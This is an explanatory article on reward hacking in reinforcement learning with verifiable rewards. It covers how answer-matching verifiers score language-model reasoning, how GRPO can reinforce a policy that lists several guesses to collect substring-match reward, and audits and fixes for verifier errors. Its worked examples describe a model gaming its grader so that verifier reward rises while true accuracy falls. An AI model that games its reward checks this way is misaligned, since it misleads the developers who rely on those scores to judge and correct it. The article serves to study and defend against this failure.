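# Reward hacking through answer matching in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

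## How a program scores a model's answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models to reason. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several attempts at a problem whose answer the developers already have. A program checks each attempt and returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method. Most open reasoning models now depend on it.

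Earlier methods used a second neural network to judge the text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports avoiding such judges for reasoning tasks because a policy can learn to fool them. A verifier, a program that compares an answer with a key, looked safer. But the verifier must first find the answer, and a model that reasons at length may mention a dozen numbers before it settles on one. If the verifier gives credit for the right number anywhere in the text, the policy can earn reward by listing many candidates without choosing one.

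### One completion under five rules

Take a simple question. Tom has 15 apples, gives away 6 and buys 8 more; how many does he have now? The dataset stores the reference answer, 17. Suppose that the policy writes this completion (the whole text it produces in response to one prompt):

```
15 - 6 = 9 and 9 + 8 = 17, so Tom has \boxed{17} apples.
Counting again: 15 - 6 = 8 and 8 + 8 = 16.
<answer>16</answer>
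```

The first line is correct, the recount contains a mistake, and the final answer is wrong. A real prompt would normally specify either a box or tags, but the example has both so that every rule can be applied to it.

| Rule | What the verifier looks at | What it finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring scoring | The whole text, for any occurrence of the reference answer | 17 | 1 |
| Last-number extraction | The last number in the text | 16 | 0 |
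| Last box | The contents of the last boxed expression | 17 | 1 |
| Answer tags | The text between the tags | 16 | 0 |
| Last-token scoring | The final token, a word or piece of a word | The end of the closing tag | 0 |

Two rules accept the completion and three reject it, although the text is the same each time.

Substring scoring began as a reasonable method for questions with several valid answers. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) rewarded a long response partly for how many reference answers it contained word for word. That part of the reward fell when a reference answer was missing, but not when the response included extra wrong answers. The method is even looser on a question with one numerical answer, because it also matches 17 inside 170 or 2017.

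PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k* also uses this rule, in combination with answer tags. It awards 100 points if the tagged text equals the reference answer. A wrong answer gets 10 points for format, or 20 if it contains the reference answer, so "16 or 17" gets 20 when either number is the reference answer.

Last-number extraction needs no special format. The training library XTuner offers it as the "flexible" way to score GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its "strict" alternative accepts only a number after four hash signs. The flexible rule can misread a completion because the last number may not be the answer. If a correct completion ended with the check "17 − 8 = 9", the rule would record 9 as the answer.

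An answer slot is a marked place for the final answer, such as a box or a pair of tags. When a completion has several boxes, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last, since a model may revise its answer. In the apple example, the model revised its answer outside the box, so this rule extracted the abandoned answer, 17. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, gives a stricter extractor that returns nothing unless the text has exactly one box. It would also have returned 17, because the text had only one box. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) instructs the policy to put the final answer between tags, checks only the text between them for correctness, and deducts from the score for text after the tags.

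Last-token scoring works for answers one token long, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It would reject even a correct answer in the format above, because every completion ends in a closing tag.

### From prompt to update

In each training step, the policy samples a group of completions for every prompt in a batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), used 64 completions per prompt. The verifier then extracts a piece of text from each completion, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer (Xin, *Where the Verifier Fails*, 2026).

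The answer extractor first finds the model's answer, using a rule like those above. Normalisation then removes differences in form that should not matter. The routine in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) deletes spaces, dollar signs, the commas in whole numbers and a fixed list of words, including "dollars", "hours", "meals" and "students". If the reference answer is 17, a final answer of "17 dollars" therefore matches, but "17 apples" does not, because "apples" is not on the list.

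The simplest test is whether the model's answer and the reference answer are identical strings. XTuner's code uses this test, and so does the GSM8K example in *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, part of the documentation for verl, a popular open training library. *Guided-RLVR* adds a numerical test with a small tolerance. Verma recommends a mathematics library that compares answers by value, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

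The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some recipes also reward the right format. The verl example gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and *DeepSeek-R1* adds a separate format reward with the same weight as the accuracy reward.

Then comes the update. GRPO does not use the raw reward. It asks how each completion did relative to the others in its group, and calls the result the advantage:

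A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of completion i and G is the size of the group. The advantage is the completion's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. When the reward comes only at the end, as in RLVR, every token of a completion receives the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference model.

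Suppose the group for the apple question has four completions. The first is the text above. The second works out the sum correctly and puts 17 in the tags. The third puts 1 in the tags, the fourth puts 29, and neither mentions 17. If the verifier checks only the tags, the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct completion gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. Under substring scoring, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the first two completions each get an advantage of +1. Training then reinforces the completion that settled on 16 as much as the one that settled on 17. It also reinforces every part of that completion equally, including the recount, because GRPO doesn't identify which tokens earned the reward.

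If all completions in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Verma reports a run on hard competition problems, with eight attempts per prompt, in which about 70% of the steps had no correct attempt and hence no learning signal. So a verifier affects training only when it gives different rewards within a group, and a wrong verdict can create such a difference as easily as a right one. Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from a theoretical analysis of GRPO, finding that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

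### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Substring scoring accepted one of the three wrong completions (the first, whose final answer was 16), so its false-positive rate was one third of the wrong answers. Last-token scoring rejected the second completion, the only correct one, so its false-negative rate was 100% of the correct answers in this tiny sample.

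*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two averages that a single reward curve does not separate. The verifier reward is the average score that the training verifier gives the policy's completions, which training aims to increase. The true reward, which the paper calls the oracle reward, is the average score that an error-free verifier would give the same completions. For the four apple completions, the true reward is 0.25 because one in four is correct. The verifier reward is 0.5 under substring scoring and 0 under last-token scoring.

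Reward hacking means raising the verifier reward in ways that do not raise the true reward. Suppose that, after more training under substring scoring, all four completions consist only of "The total could be 1, 16, 17 or 29". The verifier reward has risen from 0.5 to 1, but the true reward has fallen to zero because no completion gives a single answer. If the policy had instead learned to add and subtract more reliably, both rewards would have risen.

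A policy can learn to exploit only some false positives. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors, which are equally likely for equally correct completions whatever their wording, from systematic errors, which depend on the question and on what the completion contains. A policy cannot learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause systematic ones, for example by writing a list if the grader tends to wrongly accept lists. The false-positive rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate hundreds of steps later, when the policy's completions look different.

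The true reward is easy to define but often impossible to measure, because measuring it takes an error-free verifier, and anyone who had one would train with it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one verifier for training and a stronger one to score responses to questions held out from training. It adds that agreement with the stronger verifier does not establish that a response is correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached by faulty steps is also a false positive. Answer matching usually defines "correct" more narrowly, by whether the final answer is right.

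### Why the extractor is easy to overlook

The extractor is often a few lines of text matching inside a much larger system, and in many open pipelines those lines also produce the scores developers use to judge the system. In NVIDIA's code, which the company adapted from verl, one call returns the reward, the accuracy and the extracted answer. The reward is 1 exactly when the accuracy flag is true, so the two always match. The script in verl's *PPO Example Architecture* builds the training reward and the validation score from the same class, which picks a scoring function based on the dataset.

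An extractor with the substring fault would therefore raise both curves together. Held-out questions protect against a policy that has memorised its training problems, but not against a faulty function that marks both sets. A list of guesses that includes the right number scores as well on a new question as on an old one. The error doesn't appear in any of the reported figures, so finding it requires a second verifier or a person who reads the completions.

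The software also does not require a reward to depend on correctness. Under verl's current default, described in Ding's *Reward Loop*, a user's own scoring function takes precedence over the built-in one. The sample function in verl's older instructions returns the length of the completion divided by 100. It is a placeholder to show the required inputs, but a policy trained on it would receive more reward for every extra character.

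A loose extractor can look better than a strict one. Last-number extraction finds something in nearly every completion, as Verma notes, while a strict rule finds no answer when the box is missing or the text breaks off. But in one of Verma's evaluations, a loose fallback rule helped make a sound model look broken. The model used up its limit of 512 tokens on reasoning before it reached the box, and the fallback rule picked up an intermediate number instead. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the thinking mode off and only boxed answers counted, the trained model scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference within the noise on 200 questions. Because three settings changed at once, the case does not show how much of the problem came from the extractor, but it does show that a scoring fault can be mistaken for a fault in the model. Readers of published results can seldom check for this, because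 papers almost never report how they configured the verifier, as Xin finds. The choice of extraction method alone can move scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis can show which completions a scoring rule favours, but not whether a real policy will learn to write them. In audits, researchers run verifiers on fixed sets of answers and count the mistakes. Audits can measure the program's behaviour exactly on those answers, but a policy in training keeps changing what it writes, and nearly all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed outputs. Reports from training runs describe real policies trained with real verifiers, but the runs often change several settings at once and don't record the true reward.

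Controlled experiments fill part of that gap. The experimenter plants a known error in an otherwise exact verifier and tracks both the verifier reward and the true reward during training. Egashira and colleagues do this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact verifier is easy to write. The drawbacks are that the task is simple and the error is artificial. In an ordinary training run the true reward is unavailable, so developers must judge a rise in the verifier reward from held-out scores, preferably marked by a different verifier, and from samples of the policy's output.

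## Theory: why rewarding any mention of the answer favours lists of guesses

Under substring scoring, each extra candidate that the policy mentions is another chance to be right, and wrong candidates cost nothing.

### The expected reward of a list

Suppose that a policy has narrowed a question down to four candidate answers. On questions of this kind, its first choice turns out right 40% of the time, its second 30%, its third 20% and its fourth 10%. If it states one answer, the best it can do is to state its first choice, which earns 0.4 on average. If it mentions several, it earns the reward whenever the reference answer is among them. Only one candidate can be right, so the probabilities add up:

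expected reward = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K

Here K is the number of candidates mentioned and p_1 to p_K are their probabilities. Mentioning two candidates gives an expected reward of 0.7, three gives 0.9 and all four gives 1. Adding a candidate never lowers the sum.

Listing candidates does not raise the true reward. A completion that names three candidates and settles on none is wrong, so its true reward is zero. A completion that names three and then settles on the first is right 40% of the time, as before. The verifier reward is 0.9 in both cases. In the second case the policy is no less accurate than before, but learning which candidate is right would add little to its verifier reward.

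Listing guesses can raise the expected reward by at most one minus the probability that the first choice is correct. A policy that is right 95% of the time with a single answer can gain only 0.05, while a policy with ten equally likely candidates can gain 0.9. The incentive to list is therefore strongest on hard questions, where it is also hardest for a policy to increase its reward by reasoning better.

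These probabilities describe a class of questions. Any one question has a fixed answer, and a completion that states only that answer earns the same reward of 1 as a list that contains it. If the same question came up often enough, the policy could learn its answer. That would not help with other questions, whereas a habit of listing guesses raises the chance of reward across the whole class.

### Pass@K inside one completion

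*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) defines pass@K as the probability that at least one of K independently sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^K, and pass@1 is ordinary single-answer accuracy. Substring scoring gives the same kind of credit within one completion, because a completion that lists several guesses is rewarded if any of them is correct. A score that looks like pass@1 is therefore closer to pass@K, where K depends on how many guesses the policy lists.

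A list of K different candidates is more likely to include the right answer than K separate attempts, because separate attempts can repeat the same answer. If the policy in the example drew three answers at random with its own probabilities, at least one would be right with probability 0.635. A list of three different candidates raises that probability to 0.9.

With enough attempts, pass@K approaches 1 for any question that the model has some chance of answering. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show this in *Beyond Pass@k* with a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. A model without any RLVR training reached a pass@K of 1 when given 8,192 attempts per problem. Under substring scoring, one completion that listed all 30 values would get full marks without calculating anything. The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions, where four letters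 cover every possible answer. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@K comparisons because guessing inflates the results.

Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the questions on which at least a given share of the completions are right. They compare a model that is right half the time on every question with one that is always right on half the questions and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but as K grows, the first model's pass@K approaches 1 while the second's stays at 0.5.

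Pass@K can still be sensible to train for. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* does so to help models solve harder problems, but it combines the rewards of separate samples, so no completion gains by containing several answers. However, *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training for pass@K can lower pass@1. The slope of pass@K, 1 − (1 − p)^K, with respect to p is K(1 − p)^(K−1), which for K = 8 is about 3.8 when p is 0.1 and almost zero when p is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on prompts that the policy usually fails, and changes that help there can hurt its answers on other prompts.

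Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) reward lists on purpose in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. Their method, multi-answer RL, suits questions with several valid answers or too little information to settle on one, such as a medical diagnosis from a short description of symptoms. The prompt asks for K different candidates, each in its own pair of tags, and the reward counts how many are correct. A separate format reward discourages repeats. Puri and colleagues note that their reward is equivalent to pass@K when a question has one correct answer.

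They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to give three candidate answers, and compared it with a version trained to give one answer and sampled three times. "Top-1" in the table is the accuracy of the first candidate for the three-answer model, and of one sample picked at random for the single-answer model.

| Task | Correct answers per set: single-answer training | Correct answers per set: multi-answer training | Top-1: single | Top-1: multi |
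|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Questions with missing context (modified HotPotQA) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The sets improved on all three tasks, but the first answer got worse on diagnosis, stayed level on the questions with missing context and improved on programming. So training on sets does not always reduce single-answer accuracy, but a better set is no evidence of a better first answer. Lists also used fewer tokens. On the diagnosis task, three candidates in one completion took 677 tokens on average, against 1,191 for three separate completions.

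The task here requires a set of answers, so giving several is not an exploit. The developers fix K, and readers know that the output contains three candidates and which comes first. One variant also makes the model attach a confidence to each candidate and penalises it for poor estimates. Under substring scoring, the prompt requests one answer, but the policy can give any number, and the score is reported as if it had given one.

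### A worked GRPO group

Under GRPO, the effect of a list depends on the other completions in its group. For example, a group might contain eight completions to one question. Two are lists that contain the right answer but end on a wrong value. The other six each give a single answer, and two of those are right.

Under substring scoring, four of the eight completions earn a reward of 1, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If only the last value counts, just the two correct single answers earn 1, so the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43.

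| Completions | Number | Advantage under substring scoring | Advantage if only the last value counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that contain the answer | 2 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Correct single answers | 2 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong single answers | 4 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Average of all six single answers | 6 | −1/3 | +0.19 |

Under substring scoring, a list and a correct single answer both get +1. But the update can only change how often the policy lists guesses or commits to one answer, not whether that answer is correct. Listing averages +1 and committing averages −1/3, so the update makes lists more common. When only the last value counts, the signs reverse.

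Under the last-value rule, a list's expected reward is the probability that its last value is correct. The other candidates add nothing, so a policy does best by ending on the value most likely to be correct. The rule doesn't penalise lists as such, since a list that ends on the right value still earns full reward.

Suppose that training continues under substring scoring until seven of eight completions are lists that contain the answer and the eighth is a wrong single answer. Each list has an advantage of +0.38, while the single answer gets a heavy penalty of −2.65. Once all eight completions are lists that contain the answer, they all receive the maximum reward and every advantage is zero, so the verifier reward provides no gradient towards single answers.

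### Accidental matches

A completion can also match the reference answer without offering it as a candidate, as when plain substring scoring finds 7 inside 17. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) includes a small measurement of this effect, although its experiment was on a different subject. A small model's answers to 396 questions were scored both by plain substring and by whole words only. The substring rule accepted 10.4% and the whole-word rule 8.8%, so about one in seven of the substring matches disappeared. In another condition, where an intervention had ruined the model's answers, the substring rule accepted about four in 396 and the whole-word rule about one, so accidental matches can make up most of the score when a model gets little right.

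Whole-word matching does not find 7 in 17, but it still finds it in "3, 7 or 12". It also gives credit to a response that mentions the reference answer only to say it is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026), which uses whole-word matching as its main scorer for question answering, gives an example in which the reference answer is Edward Hopper. Whole-word matching accepts a response that says the painter is Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper.

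Long reasoning multiplies the chances of an accident. Suppose that a completion contains m numbers and that each matches the reference answer by chance with probability q. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If q = 0.05, the probability that at least one number matches the answer is 64% for m = 20 and 87% for m = 40. The formula is the same as for pass@K, with numbers in place of attempts.

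Independence is a rough assumption. If all 20 numbers are the same, the chance of a match stays at 5%. If they are all different and only an exact match counts, at most one can match, so the chances add up to 20 × 5% = 100%. Real completions fall somewhere between, because a calculation repeats some numbers and produces others that are related. The value of q also varies widely, from perhaps several per cent when answers are small whole numbers to nearly zero for an answer such as 79.637.

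A policy can move gradually towards the exploit without writing an obvious list of guesses. If completions with more intermediate results match the correct answer more often, GRPO reinforces them, and the policy learns to write out more numbers.

### Random and systematic errors

Much of the theory of imperfect verifiers concerns random errors, which depend on nothing except whether the completion is correct. A single number summarises their effect:

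J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, a correct completion receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the 0.1 common to both, so only the difference affects learning. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong completion is J divided by that standard deviation.

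Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how the share of wrong completions, p, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, wrong completions die out and noise affects only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is below zero, wrong completions take over. They tested the prediction by flipping rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

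In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) include the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. They prove that noisy rewards then lead to a strictly lower final accuracy than clean ones, however long training lasts, although the policy still ends up better than the reference model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this does not contradict Rad and colleagues, whose predicted full recovery holds only without that penalty. Gupta and Joshi's survey also shows that J alone does not determine accuracy, even when errors are random. In the programming experiments at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

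Real verifier errors also tend to cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier models of noise assume errors are independent, and tests this assumption on completions to the same prompt. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found a correlation of 0.53 across groups of eight, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that errors always occur together, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a verifier wrongly rejects every completion in a group, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so the prompt is wasted but the policy isn't taught anything false.

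The theory fails in a different way for lists, because the error rate depends on what the policy writes. In the example with four candidates, suppose the policy either states its first choice, which is right 40% of the time, or names three candidates without choosing, which is always wrong. Substring scoring makes no errors on single answers, but it passes 90% of the lists.

| Share of completions that are lists | False-positive rate | J | Verifier reward | True reward |
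|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.004 |

An audit before training would give the first row, where the verifier is almost perfect. J is positive in every row, so the theory of random errors predicts rising accuracy throughout, yet the true reward falls almost to zero. The theory fails because it assumes that all wrong completions are equally likely to be accepted. Here the verifier never accepts a wrong single answer but accepts a list 90% of the time, and the policy can learn to write lists. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse from a very low initial false-positive rate in their experiments with planted errors.

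Not every systematic error is dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined policies trained to write programs against incomplete tests, which accept some faulty code. The false positives came from gaps in the tests for particular tasks, and in all three model families the policies did not produce more false positives as training went on. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems practically unchanged. A gap in one task's tests does not give the policy a trick it can use on other tasks, whereas listing guesses works on any question with a short answer.

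Gupta and Joshi therefore call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it errs. Random errors usually just delay learning, errors that the policy cannot trigger reduce accuracy somewhat or have a bounded effect, and exploitable errors lead to plateaus or collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The equation above also has no counterpart for exploitable errors under GRPO, so the table of lists illustrates the problem but cannot be used to predict whether, or how fast, a given policy would move down its rows.

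### When a policy can learn to list

Training can reinforce only what the policy already writes. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a way of answering that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But the starting probability can be small. If 1% of completions are lists, a group of eight contains at least one list about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. With many groups in every batch, lists would appear at almost every step. A model that reasons aloud also routinely mentions alternative answers, and substring scoring already counts these as answers.

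The reward also favours lists of guesses only if the extra length carries little penalty. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, a paper on early question-answering systems, describes a scorer that measures recall, the share of the reference answer's key words that occur in the response. It ignores precision, the share of the response that is relevant. The paper justifies this by saying that the responses were roughly constant in length, because the competition capped them at 50 or 250 bytes, and it warns that responses of varying length would need to be scored on precision too. In reinforcement learning, the policy controls the length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for recall of the points in human critiques wrote critiques with far too many points, and its benchmark results got worse as its training reward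 rose.

If each extra candidate lowers the reward by c, the policy gains by adding candidates until the next one's probability of being correct falls below c. In the example, a penalty of 0.15 would still leave a list of three as the best choice. A length penalty therefore has to be steep and start early. *MaskSearch* (2025), which trained models to answer questions with a search tool, first rewarded recall on the extracted final answer, and the policy padded that answer with irrelevant text. *MaskSearch* then added a penalty, but only for answers more than eight times as long as the reference answer. Each doubling beyond that lowered the reward by 0.2. When the reference answer was one word, the policy could thus name eight one-word candidates without penalty. Answers became much shorter, but the policy still listed candidates within the limit. Checking only the marked answer therefore does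 not by itself prevent the policy from listing guesses there.

Dividing the reward by the number of candidates named would be a strict enough penalty. In the example with four candidates, it changes the expected rewards for naming one, two, three or four of them from 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 to 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25. The expected reward becomes the average probability of the candidates named, which can never exceed the probability of the most likely one. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) tried a similar penalty on a model that names the emotions in a video, after finding that the model produced long strings of emotion words to improve its chance of a match.

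Finally, a list must earn a higher reward than a single answer. Whether it does depends on the question and the verifier. A policy gains little from listing when it is nearly certain of the answer, or when there are too many possible answers to cover. A verifier that checks meaning may also reject the list. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) prompted models to embed several answers in a vague but confident response, then had other language models compare the responses with reference answers. These matchers still rated the responses less correct than ordinary ones, though the tactic did much better under continuous scoring than under binary scoring. But the models were only following a prompt, whereas reinforcement learning would have searched for wording that the matchers accepted.

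## Audits: how often answer extractors err on fixed outputs

Whether a model is rewarded for listing guesses depends on what the verifier accepts, which an audit can measure without training a model. Researchers run the verifier on answers whose correctness they already know, and usually report its precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which equals one minus the false-negative rate. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 48 of those and 2 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 48/50, or 0.96, and its recall is 48/60, or 0.80.

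These rates don't account for the outputs a policy would learn to write to earn the reward. Several of the teams below also trained policies with the verifiers they had audited, and the results did not always match the audit.

### Rule-based verifiers on real completions

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference answer or not. Two people judged 1,000 examples, including some science questions, and agreed with GPT-4o almost completely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

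The team ran three common rule-based verifiers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the models. The verl verifier mostly compares strings. The Qwen-Math verifier and Hugging Face's Math-Verify parse the mathematics, so they can recognise some equivalent expressions. Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets, but recall was lower. The last column shows a separate test on general science questions.

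| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | Science (WebInstruct-Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based verifiers, which means that 14% of correct answers receive no reward. However, that figure matches only the verl verifier. The two verifiers that parse mathematics reject about half as many correct answers as verl does.

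Some of the rejected answers differ from the reference only in notation, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Recall also fell as the models got stronger. The paper attributes this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers have more complicated forms. A verifier that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for false negatives on a larger scale. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. They counted a rejected response as correct only if two language models both approved it, which happened for 87,000, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of these found that 199 were correct.

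According to the paper's abstract, over 38% of responses suffer from false negatives, but the 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses. False negatives make up under 9% of all generated responses.

The error count also depends on which answers are treated as equivalent. Xu and colleagues found that differences in wording caused the most errors, followed by formatting and notation. Some of their examples are clearly equivalent, such as "1 and 3" for "1,3". Others are debatable, such as 85.71 for 600/7 or 1.3% for 1.27%, which the checker was right to reject if the question required an exact answer.

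False negatives were more common in training. When the team trained two Qwen models with Prime Verifier as the reward, about 20% of completions were correct but rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no attempt for 50% of prompts, while the reviewing models found no correct attempt for only 35%. GRPO therefore lost the learning signal from about 15% of prompts. These figures are probably higher than in an ordinary run, because the training problems were ones where Prime Verifier had rejected at least one response.

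### Answers rewritten without changing their value

Xin avoids labeling by constructing answers known to be correct or incorrect. The audit rewrites 4,990 reference answers. Some rewrites preserve the answer's value, such as adding a full stop or using a different LaTeX command for a fraction, and others change it, so a verifier errs whenever it rejects the first kind or accepts the second. Testing four verifiers on 43 kinds of rewrite produced 307,420 verdicts. The table counts only the equivalent rewrites that each verifier is claimed to handle.

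| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade: exact string, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

Whitespace and punctuation, rather than mathematical differences, caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Both settings accept the LaTeX code for one half but reject the same code followed by a full stop. The cascade crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the rewrites and rejected none of the rest. If a training system scores a crash as zero, the policy receives the same reward as it would for a rejection.

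Math-Verify accepted 95% of the correct MATH answers in the audit by Huang and colleagues, but a much smaller share of Xin's rewrites. The results are compatible because real models do not produce each kind of rewrite as often as Xin's test does. Xin's percentages show which kinds of rewrite a verifier fails on, but not how much reward a training run would lose.

The results also depend on how the answer reaches the comparison routine. When Xin put correct answers in a box, Math-Verify accepted 75.1% in its default setting and 8.0% in its other setting. The string normaliser accepted none, because it is designed to run after another program has removed the box. Xin does not count these rejections as faults, but a developer who paired that normaliser with an extractor that leaves the box in place would reject every correct answer.

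Xin found one systematic false positive in the cascade, which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. For a reference answer of 10,000, that allows an error of 1, so the cascade accepts 10,001. In a test with 1,287 answers that were off by one, it accepted all those with reference answers of 10,000 or more and none of the rest, for an overall rate of 16.0%. The other three verifiers rejected all 1,287. This tolerance would be hard to exploit, because a policy would still have to come within 0.01% of the right answer.

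### Rechecking rejected answers with a language model

Since these rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject correct ones, developers can trust the rules when they accept an answer and send only the rejected answers to a language model. Huang and colleagues built such a hybrid from Math-Verify and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model. On the fixed answers, it raised recall by about three points and kept precision at about 98%.

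The hybrid also improved accuracy when used in training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, once with Math-Verify alone and once with the hybrid. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0% before training. At the best checkpoint of each run, it was 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The 2.3-point gain required 25.7% more training time.

TinyV, a model from Xu and colleagues, does the same job for answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, a set of 250 questions that the team chose because their answers are hard to verify. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while changes on the other three benchmarks ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points. A language model graded the 250 questions, and language models had also labelled TinyV's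 training data, so the largest gain was measured by a judge similar to those that labelled the training data.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had less success with simple rechecking in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV and restored the reward when TinyV disagreed with the rules. Average accuracy rose for only one of the four models they trained. Rechecking so few answers may partly explain why their results differed from those of Xu and colleagues.

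Cai and colleagues did better when they also used the rechecks to estimate the false-negative rate, f, and adjusted the update accordingly. Accepted completions get a weight of f, and rejected ones get f − 1. If f is 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The verifier accepts 80% of correct completions and rejects 20%, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and false negatives no longer push them down on average. A wrong completion that the verifier always rejects still gets −0.8.

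| Model | Before training | Rules only | Rules and rechecks | Rechecks and adjusted update | LLM judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 27.0 |
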